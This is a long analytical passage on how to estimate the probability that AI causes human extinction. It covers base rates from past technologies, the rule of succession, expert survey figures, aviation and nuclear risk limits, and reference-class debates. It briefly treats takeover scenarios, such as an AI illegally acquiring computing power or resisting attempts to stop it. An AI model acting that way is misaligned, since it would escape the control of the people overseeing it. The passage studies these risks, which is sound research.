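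Those who make this case also cite the history of safety regulation. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all cut corners on safety as long as other people suffered the consequences, and regulation stopped them by making the companies pay for the harm. More recently Cruise, a self-driving car company, deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, had a worse safety record and lost its licence. These examples show that societies can learn to manage dangerous technologies, but the lessons came from accidents that left most people alive, so the examples are better evidence about ordinary AI failures than about one that kills everyone.

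Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an advanced AI system causes a disaster by acting against the intentions of the people who built or use it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, and that research could find out. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. If there is a good chance that the risk from AI is zero, the estimate from the 24 survivals falls far below 4 percent.

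In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how good that chance is. They distrust numerical estimates of such risks and would probably not endorse the calculations with 24 technologies. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, and someone who agrees with them about it can still think there is a 10 or 20 percent chance of something far worse. They leave out military AI and don't try to say what will follow the period of advanced AI they describe. They also base part of their case for control on their April 2025 prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If that prediction is wrong, controlling AI will be harder than they expect.

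### Later versions and the burden of proof

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to the advice that we should treat AI as we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. They extended this to AI systems that improve themselves, arguing that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where a better design can't remove them. They also wrote that if they are mistaken, they are more likely to be "wrong wholesale than slightly wrong". That makes their view hard to use as support for a very low estimate, because a forecaster who gives their whole picture an 85 percent chance of being right still has to estimate the risk of extinction in the other 15 percent.

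Critics of the view that AI is a normal technology dispute the parts of it that bear on extinction risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other things, that control is enough without alignment and that speculative risks can be set aside. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI normal. That seems logically right, because a technology can spread as slowly as electricity did and still be much more dangerous once it has spread.

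In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed that AI's effect on jobs has so far looked normal, but he thought its risks were not normal, because new dangers emerge that even the developers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They conceded that slow adoption is no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. They proposed strengthening society's defences rather than restricting who may have powerful AI, because they thought restrictions would gain a few months at most.

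In that reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also come closest to putting the burden of proof on the pessimist. They argue that a government needs a stronger justification for restricting something because of anticipated harms than because of demonstrated ones, and a stronger one still if the restrictions fall on companies that did not cause the harm or if the government bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. This principle is reasonable, but it concerns what governments may do, and a person could accept it while believing that the risk of extinction is 30 percent.

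Burden of proof also works differently in forecasting than in policy. A government that lacks evidence can decline to act, but a forecaster who lacks evidence still has to give a probability. If a pessimist fails to show that AI is different, then by the argument from the record she should return to an estimate of about 2 to 4 percent, rather than zero. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million is departing from that estimate too and needs a reason, such as a well-supported version of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how societies keep technology under control.

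## The case that a risk of 4 to 12 percent is not reassuring

A forecaster who knows nothing special about AI and estimates a 4 percent risk of extinction is still estimating a serious risk. Few people would board an aircraft with a 4 percent chance of crashing, and extinction would kill billions of people who never chose to take the risk. A reader can therefore accept both the 4 and the 12 percent calculations and find them frightening. Whether these figures seem low depends on the comparison, and people who find the record of past technologies comforting usually compare these figures with the estimates of the most pessimistic people in AI.

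### Published estimates of the risk from AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book on superhuman AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares as calling everyone's death "the most likely outcome", but gives no number. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews with AI laboratory staff. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and spoke mostly to those with something to say, so the series doesn't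 show what laboratory staff think in general.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a still higher figure, putting the danger at 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. His estimate appears in the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* by Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who considers predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible.

The heads of the AI companies tend to be vaguer. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a 2023 statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI, but the statement gave no probability. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was more specific. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill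 us all?* (2026) reports his estimate of more than 10 percent for human extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives 10 percent and a similar horizon, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

Surveys include researchers whom journalists don't interview. AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers about the risk since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, gives a median estimate of 10 percent and a mean of 18.3 percent for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median had been 5 percent a year earlier. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 invited researchers replied.

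The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. In its 2022 tournament, it asked both groups about human extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes its 2026 panel, which was instead asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The table places these estimates beside the two figures from the record. It also includes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate from *The Precipice* (2020).

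| Estimate | Source of the estimate | Date | Outcome | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most likely" | Soares | 2026 | Everyone dies | None given |
| About 50% | Irving | 2026 | Extinction | None given |
| 25% | Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| **11.7%** | **Upper bound from 24 survivals** | | **Extinction** | **Per technology** |
| Over 10% | Hubinger | 2026 | Extinction | Ten years |
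| 10% | Hinton | 2026 | AI kills all humans | Perhaps ten years |
| 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) | AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | None given |
| 10% | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | 100 years |
| 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow | Experts on the 2026 panel | May–June 2026 | Over a tenth of humanity dies | By 2100 |
| **3.8%** | **Rule of succession after 24 survivals** | | **Extinction** | **Next technology** |
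| 3% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2022 | Extinction | By 2100 |

The 3.8 percent figure is lower than those in the first three rows, but it is ten times the superforecasters' median. A superforecaster who replaced her own judgment with the rule of succession would have to become much more worried. The superforecasters do take the danger of AI seriously. In 2026 their median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 was 70 percent, slightly above the experts' 62 percent. They differ from the pessimists in how likely they think an accident is to lead to human extinction.

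Four estimates of the risk from AI are all 10 percent, but they don't corroborate one another because they refer to very different events. Hinton's is the chance that everyone dies, perhaps within a decade. The median AI researcher's also covers futures in which people survive but are powerless, and Ord's covers any permanent destruction of humanity's prospects. NDTV cites a report in which more than 270 experts gave a 10 percent chance to an event that kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion in the next five years, unless safeguards improve.

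Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the AI Impacts question and got a median answer of 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk doubts that the models' answers are independent judgments, since their training data probably include the polls.

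The disagreement among human experts is the more informative result. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey answered 1 percent or less and another quarter 25 percent or more. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic experts who were just as divided. Three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80 percent, while others thought the evidence for any such catastrophe very weak. The figures from the record can therefore look high or low depending on the expert.

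### Per technology and by 2100

The two figures from the record have no fixed end date. They cover the whole period until one technology has matured and spread through the economy, which can take most of a century. The closest match in the table is the AI Impacts question, which sets no deadline. A deadline seems to make little difference, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that versions of the question with and without a 100-year limit get similar answers.

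Hinton and Hubinger are estimating the risk over roughly ten years. A 10 percent risk in every decade until 2100 would give a total risk of 54 percent, but their estimates don't imply that total, because the danger may be concentrated in the years when AI first becomes more capable than people, and then pass.

To turn the record's figure into a risk by 2100, one needs to guess how many general-purpose technologies will arrive by then. Fourteen of the 24 date from the last 250 years, or about one every 18 years, which suggests four more by the end of the century. If none of *n* technologies has caused extinction, the rule of succession gives the probability that at least one of the next *m* will:

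*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

After 24 technologies without extinction, the rule that gives a 4 percent risk for the next technology gives 4/29, or 14 percent, for four more this century. This figure is better compared with Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years than with his 1 in 10 for AI. The similarity between 14 percent and 1 in 6 means little, because Ord reached his estimate by judging individual threats.

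### What other fields tolerate

Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. The estimate of 3.8 percent for one technology is nearly 400 times as high, and the bound is nearly 1,200 times as high. Part of the gap arises because a longer record of survival gives a lower figure, even when nobody knows anything else about the danger. Our species has lived through about 2,000 centuries, and applying the rule of succession to those gives a risk of 0.05 percent for the next century.

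Aviation regulators accept only much smaller risks. Under American and European guidance for airliners, any single failure condition that could bring down the aircraft should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a total limit of one in ten million per hour and divided it among an assumed hundred possible failures. At that total rate, a passenger would have to fly continuously for about 45 years before her risk of dying from a system failure reached 3.8 percent.

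Nuclear regulators accept somewhat higher probabilities for somewhat smaller accidents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for damage to the core and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactive material. A reactor that only just met the second benchmark would have a 0.07 percent chance of such a release between now and 2100. That is about a fiftieth of the estimated risk of extinction from the next technology, even though a large release would leave nearly everyone on Earth alive.

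Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which developed its limits with nuclear power stations in mind, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industry may impose on any member of the public. An extinction risk of 3.8 percent, spread evenly from now to 2100, is a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,900 for every person alive, or five times that limit. At the bound of 11.7 percent, the yearly risk is 17 times the limit. Regulators are also stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. The Executive regards an accident with 50 or more deaths as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years.

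With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 3.8 percent risk of extinction means 320 million expected deaths, several times the death toll of the Second World War. If the risk were as high as the bound, the figure would be 970 million. Even at the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, it would be 32 million. These figures are averages of two outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which no one does, and they leave out the people who would never be born.

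### How many harmless technologies it would take

The record is too short to bring the estimated risk down to a level regulators accept. Excluding a risk of *p* or more with 95 percent confidence requires at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*) technologies without an extinction. Under the rule of succession, fewer cases are enough to bring the estimate down to the same level, but still far more than 24.

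| Risk per technology | Cases needed to exclude anything higher | Cases needed for the rule of succession |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 998 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,998 |

Even if every new general-purpose technology were perfectly safe, and one arrived every 18 years, it would take nearly 5,000 years to lower the upper bound on the risk per technology to 1 percent by counting them. Lowering it to 0.1 percent would take more than 50,000 years.

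Aviation has the same difficulty. No manufacturer could fly a new aircraft for long enough to show a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. Engineers instead test components, work out which combinations of failures would be fatal, and add backup systems so that several parts would have to fail together to cause a crash. The low figure comes from knowing how the aircraft works. Regulators would not certify an aircraft just because it had completed 24 uneventful flights.

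### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argues that humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck, since it cannot tell whether a technology is a black ball before inventing it, or uninvent it afterwards. His best-known example is nuclear weapons, which turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Physicists could not have known this beforehand, and if there had been an easy method, any small group could have destroyed a city.

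Bostrom's urn illustrates why a small risk per technology might still be alarming, since people keep drawing from it. He gives no probability of drawing a black ball, however, and his definition of one covers disasters well short of extinction. The rule of succession gives a probability of 24/49, or 49 percent, for at least one extinction in the next 24 technologies. At a fixed risk of 1 percent each, the probability would be 21 percent, and at 0.1 percent each, 2.4 percent.

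One toy model, which its author presents with many doubts, combines Bostrom's urn with the rule of succession to estimate the risk of extinction over the next century. The rule requires the numbers of past and future draws, which depend on what counts as a draw, so the author tries four definitions. The last column below, calculated from the same rule, gives the chance that humanity would have survived the past draws.

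| One draw is | Past draws | Draws in the next century | Risk in the next century | Chance of surviving the past draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year since the beginning of farming | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| A year since about 1750 | 250 | 100 | 28% | 1 in 251 |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% | 1 in 620 billion |
| A billion dollars of output since 1750 | 3.9 million | 38 million | 90% | 1 in 3.9 million |

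When the number of draws is large, the rule gives the share of all draws, past and future, that fall in the next century. Counting by economic output gives 90 percent because, if output grows 2 percent a year, the total over the next hundred years will be about nine times the total over the last two and a half centuries. Choosing a unit means assuming something about what creates the danger, and the historical record can't show which assumption is right.

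The last column makes the higher rows hard to believe. Someone who started with the rule's assumptions and counted years of human life would have given humanity a 1 in 620 billion chance of surviving this long. The model's author concludes only that humanity may have so much left to invent that its survival so far can't make anyone confident about the future. That conclusion doesn't depend on the 62 or 90 percent figures.

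### How much of the 4 percent comes from the prior

The only extinction behind the 3.8 percent figure is the imaginary one that Laplace's rule adds to the record, so the alarming reading is wrong to treat the figure as a measured danger. The rule starts at 50 percent, and every real case has lowered the estimate. It is still 3.8 percent because there have been only 24 cases.

The rule gives the same answer for anything that has happened 24 times without killing everyone. If a company has launched 24 breakfast cereals, the rule gives the 25th a 3.8 percent chance of causing human extinction, with an upper bound of 11.7 percent. Since these figures are the same for cereals as for AI, they can't be a warning about AI.

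The forecast risk of human extinction from the next 24 technologies depends even more on the prior. The same history gives 49 percent with Laplace's prior, 29 percent with the Jeffreys prior, and 1.9 percent with a prior that assigns a 50 percent chance to there being no risk at all and otherwise follows Laplace's.

This reply refutes the claim that the record reveals a 4 percent danger, but two parts of the alarming reading survive it. The first is that the record can't show that a technology is safe to anything like the standard of aviation or nuclear power. Nobody worries about the 25th cereal because people know what cereal is made of and what it does in the body, not because the first 24 were harmless. Anyone who estimates the risk from AI at well below 1 percent needs the same kind of knowledge about AI.

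The stakes also make even small probabilities matter. Under the prior that gives a 50 percent chance to no risk at all, the risk of extinction from the next technology is 0.15 percent, or about 12 million expected deaths. That figure comes mostly from a prior too, so it isn't evidence of danger either. But someone who holds this prior and thinks it is generous to technology is still not justified in ignoring the risk.

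### When a few percent might be worth accepting

All these yardsticks leave out what people would get in return for the risk. Passengers accept some danger to travel, and AI might make everyone much richer or cure diseases. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk those gains could justify.

In Jones's main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. He values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption, based on what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. One more year of AI then brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss of 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent, so people should go ahead. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the expected loss would be 12 percent, and they should never start.

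As people grow richer, another car or holiday adds less to their lives, while being alive to enjoy what they have becomes more valuable. Eventually, another year of growth is no longer worth the risk. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should keep using AI for 40 years, after which they would be 55 times richer and would have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and would have run a total risk of 4.4 percent.

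The same assumptions can be applied to a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone or permanently raises consumption. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Consumption rises | Each doubling adds as much as the last | Each doubling adds half as much | Each doubling adds a quarter as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| Without limit | Any risk short of certainty | 14% | 8% |

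A risk of 3.8 percent is worth taking in all nine cells of the table, but a risk of 11.7 percent is worth taking in only four, and never when consumption only doubles. Where the value of extra wealth falls quickly, even unlimited wealth can't justify a risk above 8 percent, because people who already live comfortably have more to lose than to gain.

Longer lives would justify more risk than extra money would. Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, people might reasonably accept an extinction risk of around 25 percent, even if extra consumption were worth little to them, because AI could then extend lives as well as end them.

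His calculations count only people now alive. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations would be a further tragedy should accept much less risk. He also assumes that everyone shares in the gains, but in reality a few companies are taking the gamble and exposing everyone else to it.

AI could also be delayed rather than given up forever. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean about 30 million more deaths, or about 0.36 percent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.36 percentage points. If the risk is 4 percent and a year of safety research could remove a tenth of it, the expected gains and losses from waiting are roughly equal. If the risk is 0.38 percent, as the superforecasters thought, a year's delay would have to remove almost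 all of it to be worthwhile by the same count.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones also considers spending money on safety without delaying AI. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when setting safety rules. By that standard, removing a 3.8 percent risk of death would be worth $380,000 to each American, about four times the country's yearly output per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing the risk can be justified even for people who care nothing about future generations. How much more to spend depends on how far the money would lower the risk, and nobody has good evidence on that.

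## The case that the record does not apply to AI

A courier has delivered parcels to 24 houses with dogs, and no dog has bitten her. By the rule of succession, the chance that the dog at the 25th house bites her is 1 in 26. If the 25th house has a tiger instead, the rule still gives 1 in 26, but she would be foolish to rely on it.

The dogs are exchangeable with each other but not with the tiger. Suppose that before her first delivery someone had offered to swap the animals at the third house and the last. She wouldn't have cared if both were dogs she knew nothing about, but she would have cared a great deal if one was a tiger. Formally, a series of cases is exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes is equally probable. Before anyone has seen any results, every case in such a series must therefore have the same probability of ending badly.

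One test of whether the record of 24 general-purpose technologies applies to AI is whether someone who had never seen it would have given the wheel and AI the same chance of killing everyone. Hardly anyone would. Pessimists reject the inference from the record because they think AI is clearly more dangerous than the earlier technologies. Others, who are sceptical of all such numbers, think nobody knows how AI compares with those technologies, so no count of past cases can give the odds.

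### AI as a new species

Pessimists say that AI is the first technology that could both pursue goals of its own and outthink the people who made it. Domesticated animals, the second entry on the list, also have goals of their own, but they can't outthink people. Pessimists add that earlier machines mostly made up for human weaknesses, such as our limited speed, strength and skill at arithmetic. People came to dominate other animals through general intelligence, which no earlier technology could match.

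Freitas-Groff quotes Bostrom comparing our position to that of gorillas. Their fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and ours could come to depend on a superintelligent machine. On this view, AI is comparable to the arrival of a more capable species, so the safety of the printing press is irrelevant to the risk from AI.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten compared two classes of precedent for AI. Cowen had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that nobody can foresee those of AI either, and that extinction is only one distant possibility among many. Alexander guessed that Cowen might be relying on a base rate: people have made about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none killed humanity. But Alexander replied that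 an intelligent species has given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as *Homo habilis* did to *Homo erectus*, and that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. The first class suggests a risk of about 0 percent and the second about 100 percent. Under Laplace's rule, the estimates become 1 percent and 93 percent.

Alexander argued that choosing a base rate takes an argument, and that Cowen hadn't made one. He didn't claim that the second class was the right one. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, they would have no base rate for what happens next, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is killing us, wouldn't justify putting the risk at 1 percent, because anyone could halve that figure by thinking of another hundred.

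Alexander puts the risk of extinction from AI at 33 percent, a judgment he says he reached after a lot of thought. He also holds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. This rule is less convincing because, as with the list of alien motives, the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. Extinction gets 50 percent if the only options are that AI kills everyone or doesn't, but 33 percent if the second option is split into killing some people and killing nobody.

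In another version of the comparison, the peoples of North America could have reasoned that basket weaving and their other inventions had all turned out well, but they could have inferred nothing from this about the Europeans who were about to land. The usual reply is that people design AI and choose which systems to keep, whereas the peoples of North America had no such control over what the Europeans were like.

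Yudkowsky objects instead to how people use base rates in arguments. Forecasters take the "outside view" when they predict from similar past cases instead of the details of the case at hand. Yudkowsky's post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* criticizes people who invoke the outside view and then treat the matter as closed. If someone raises a detail about AI, they reply that such details feel persuasive but usually mislead, which rules out every detail in advance. Freitas-Groff answers that a reference class should start the conversation rather than end it. That concedes the main point, because it allows details about AI to count as evidence.

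### How often new species wiped out old ones

The comparison of AI to a successor species needs checking as much as the record of technologies does. According to Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, discussions of the risk often suggest that more intelligent species "naturally" drive less intelligent ones to extinction. The history of the human family supports this only weakly.

Alexander's examples are mostly pairs of ancestor and descendant species. If a population of *Homo habilis* slowly turned into *Homo erectus*, then *Homo habilis* disappeared without anyone killing it. Freitas-Groff excludes such cases from his claim that new species very rarely cause others to go extinct.

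A reader of his study suggested a closer comparison, with the other human species that were alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared. Freitas-Groff had considered it but left it out because the evidence was too unclear. He had found loose claims that our species drove many of the others extinct, but the best paper he knew of attributed most of the extinctions to climate change. Some of the others also interbred with *Homo sapiens* instead of dying out. He thought our species might have driven the Neanderthals extinct, and was more doubtful about *Homo floresiensis*, a small species from Indonesia. That makes perhaps one such extinction among roughly 18 human species, or about 6 percent. Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 10 percent for one in 18, and 15 percent for two in 18.

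If those counts are roughly right, the two classes give estimates much closer together than Alexander's 0 and 100 percent. Using 18 human species instead of 24 technologies raises the estimate from 4 percent to 10 or 15 percent, still far below what the most worried people believe. Pessimists can reply that interbreeding saved part of the Neanderthal line, and humans can't interbreed with software. So the species that merged with ours should perhaps be dropped from the count instead of scored as survivors, and nobody knows how many would then be left.

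The evidence from other animals is firmer, but it can support almost any answer. Freitas-Groff averaged the losses of megafauna and of other groups of mammals over the great apes, and also averaged over all primates.

| Species lost | Humans only | Average over 8 great apes | Average over 450 primates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna, soon after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, soon after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
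| All mammals, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The highest figure in the table is about 1,400 times the lowest. He also looked at mammals that people had introduced to islands, because these arrive suddenly with abilities the local animals have never encountered. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, but new herbivores didn't raise it.

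How far to average depends on whether intelligence becomes dangerous gradually or only past some threshold. Freitas-Groff cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never had any control over what happens to mice. If only human-level intelligence gives a species that kind of power, the relevant column is the first, which contains a single case. Freitas-Groff leans towards thinking that the species figures are too low for AI, because absolute intelligence probably matters as well as relative intelligence. But he adds that they might be too high, because humans may get to design the AI, whereas other species had no say in the design of humans.

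### The view that no class will do

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think the record can be turned into a probability, even though they see AI as a normal technology and so might be expected to side with those who cite the record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment backed by a good track record, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

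Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a single correct reference class, and say the problem is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20 percent if she used a different set of past accidents, which is a difference she can tolerate. The choice is harder in geopolitics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. The problem is worse still for extinction from AI. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

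A good theory can make up for a lack of cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have recorded, because they understand how frequency varies with size. No comparable theory exists for AI, where the unknowns include future inventions and how governments will respond to them.

If the record does not apply, estimates of the risk have to rest on judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 percent, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

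Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show whom to believe. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1 percent. It would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster had the better score. So past scores barely help in choosing between someone who puts the risk from AI at 1 percent and someone who puts it at one in a million.

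They object only to using such numbers in public policy, because a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which a guess does not provide. They accept forecasting as research and agree that past technologies can teach qualitative lessons. So they can class AI with electricity and still reject the inference from 24 survivals to a 4 percent risk.

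Readers of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low enough to make restrictions unnecessary. The essay advises governments to choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. Another pointed out that officials have to decide how much to spend on a danger, and that any decision implies some view of how likely it is. This seems right even if officials refuse to write down a number, though refusing may stop people from treating a guess as a measurement.

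One reader objected that there is no baseline for the risk from AI without safeguards, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the risk from asteroids on the assumption that nobody tries to deflect them. The 24 technologies also lack such a baseline. Humanity survived them with whatever precautions people took at the time, so their base rate applies to AI only if AI has comparable safeguards.

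Lohn (2026) takes a milder position in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. He agrees there is little empirical evidence, but says expert judgment may be the best evidence available. He wants analysts to use other ways of handling uncertainty instead of always asking experts for a probability.

### Probabilities that evidence does not settle

The objections so far don't rule out that a perfect reasoner could get a reliable probability from the available evidence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power couldn't.

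The paper calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, because people who start with different opinions have to converge as the observations come in. The evidence on whether AI will kill everyone doesn't favor any of the competing theories over the others, so that probability isn't canonical.

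The argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the odds after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance to a theory on which advanced AI kills everyone, and another gives it 2 percent. If the theory and its rival both predict the world exactly as it is today, the Bayes factor is 1, and the two people stay at 50 and 2 percent however much they read. The argument's term for this is evidential screening. For the same reason, humanity's survival of 24 earlier technologies gives no reason to change the estimate of a pessimist about AI who never thought technologies like the wheel were dangerous.

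New evidence can even move people's estimates of the risk further apart. Suppose an AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws in widely used software. Someone who worries about losing control of AI raises her estimate because she sees a sign that capabilities are advancing faster than safety. Someone who expects governments to act after a scare lowers his because he sees a useful warning.

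The essay does set a limit on how far ideal reasoners can disagree. It treats a framework as a kind of programming language, in which theories that are shorter to write down start with higher probabilities. Two such languages can differ by at most the length of the programs that translate between them. Each bit of translation can at most double the gap in the odds, so with ten bits in total, one reasoner could give a theory even odds while another gave it a 1 in 1,000 chance. Real differences in outlook probably take far more than ten bits to translate, so the limit is loose.

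The essay also discusses outcomes such as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Nobody could confirm such a loss by watching for any finite time, because people might always recover later. This problem matters much less for extinction, because the question of whether any humans are alive in 2100 has a definite answer.

One commenter argued that the inhabitants of a planet no meteor has ever hit could still work out from physics that a Moon-sized one heading straight for them was dangerous. He thought an ideal reasoner could do the same for AI, since arguments about it rely on claims about algorithms, economics and politics that can be checked. The author agreed about the meteor, because everyone accepts how meteors work, but said that people dispute the mechanism for AI and that more facts don't help if both sides expected them.

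The commenter is partly right. Evidential screening follows if the rival theories predict the same observations, but in practice people disagree about things that will be visible long before any catastrophe. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuasion. The author also claims that a thousand years of safe AI development would leave people's starting opinions unchanged. That can't be true of a pessimist who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone within a few years of its arrival, because she would have been wrong for centuries.

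The author suggests that the two sides agree on warning signs in advance. They might accept, for instance, that a catastrophe would come only after an AI system had illegally acquired $100 million of computing power on its own, and settle which way each side's view would shift if that happened. Noema similarly proposes a series of checkpoints on any path to extinction that would show when the danger was becoming more pressing. Neither proposal uses the 24 technologies.

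### The defenders' answer

The defenders' reply that each of the 24 technologies was once new is partly persuasive. Crops were the first technology that reproduced itself, writing was the first that kept knowledge outside anyone's head, and computers soon beat their makers at arithmetic. If a new property were enough to exclude a technology from the class, all 24 would have been excluded, and we could not use past technologies to judge new ones.

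Some new properties matter more than others. A courier who has met 24 dogs can treat an unfamiliar breed as one more dog even if its coat is a colour she has never seen, but she has less reason to do so if its teeth are four times as long. Goals and superior intelligence seem more like the longer teeth, because they directly affect whether a technology could resist attempts to stop it. This doesn't settle how much they should change an estimate of the risk.

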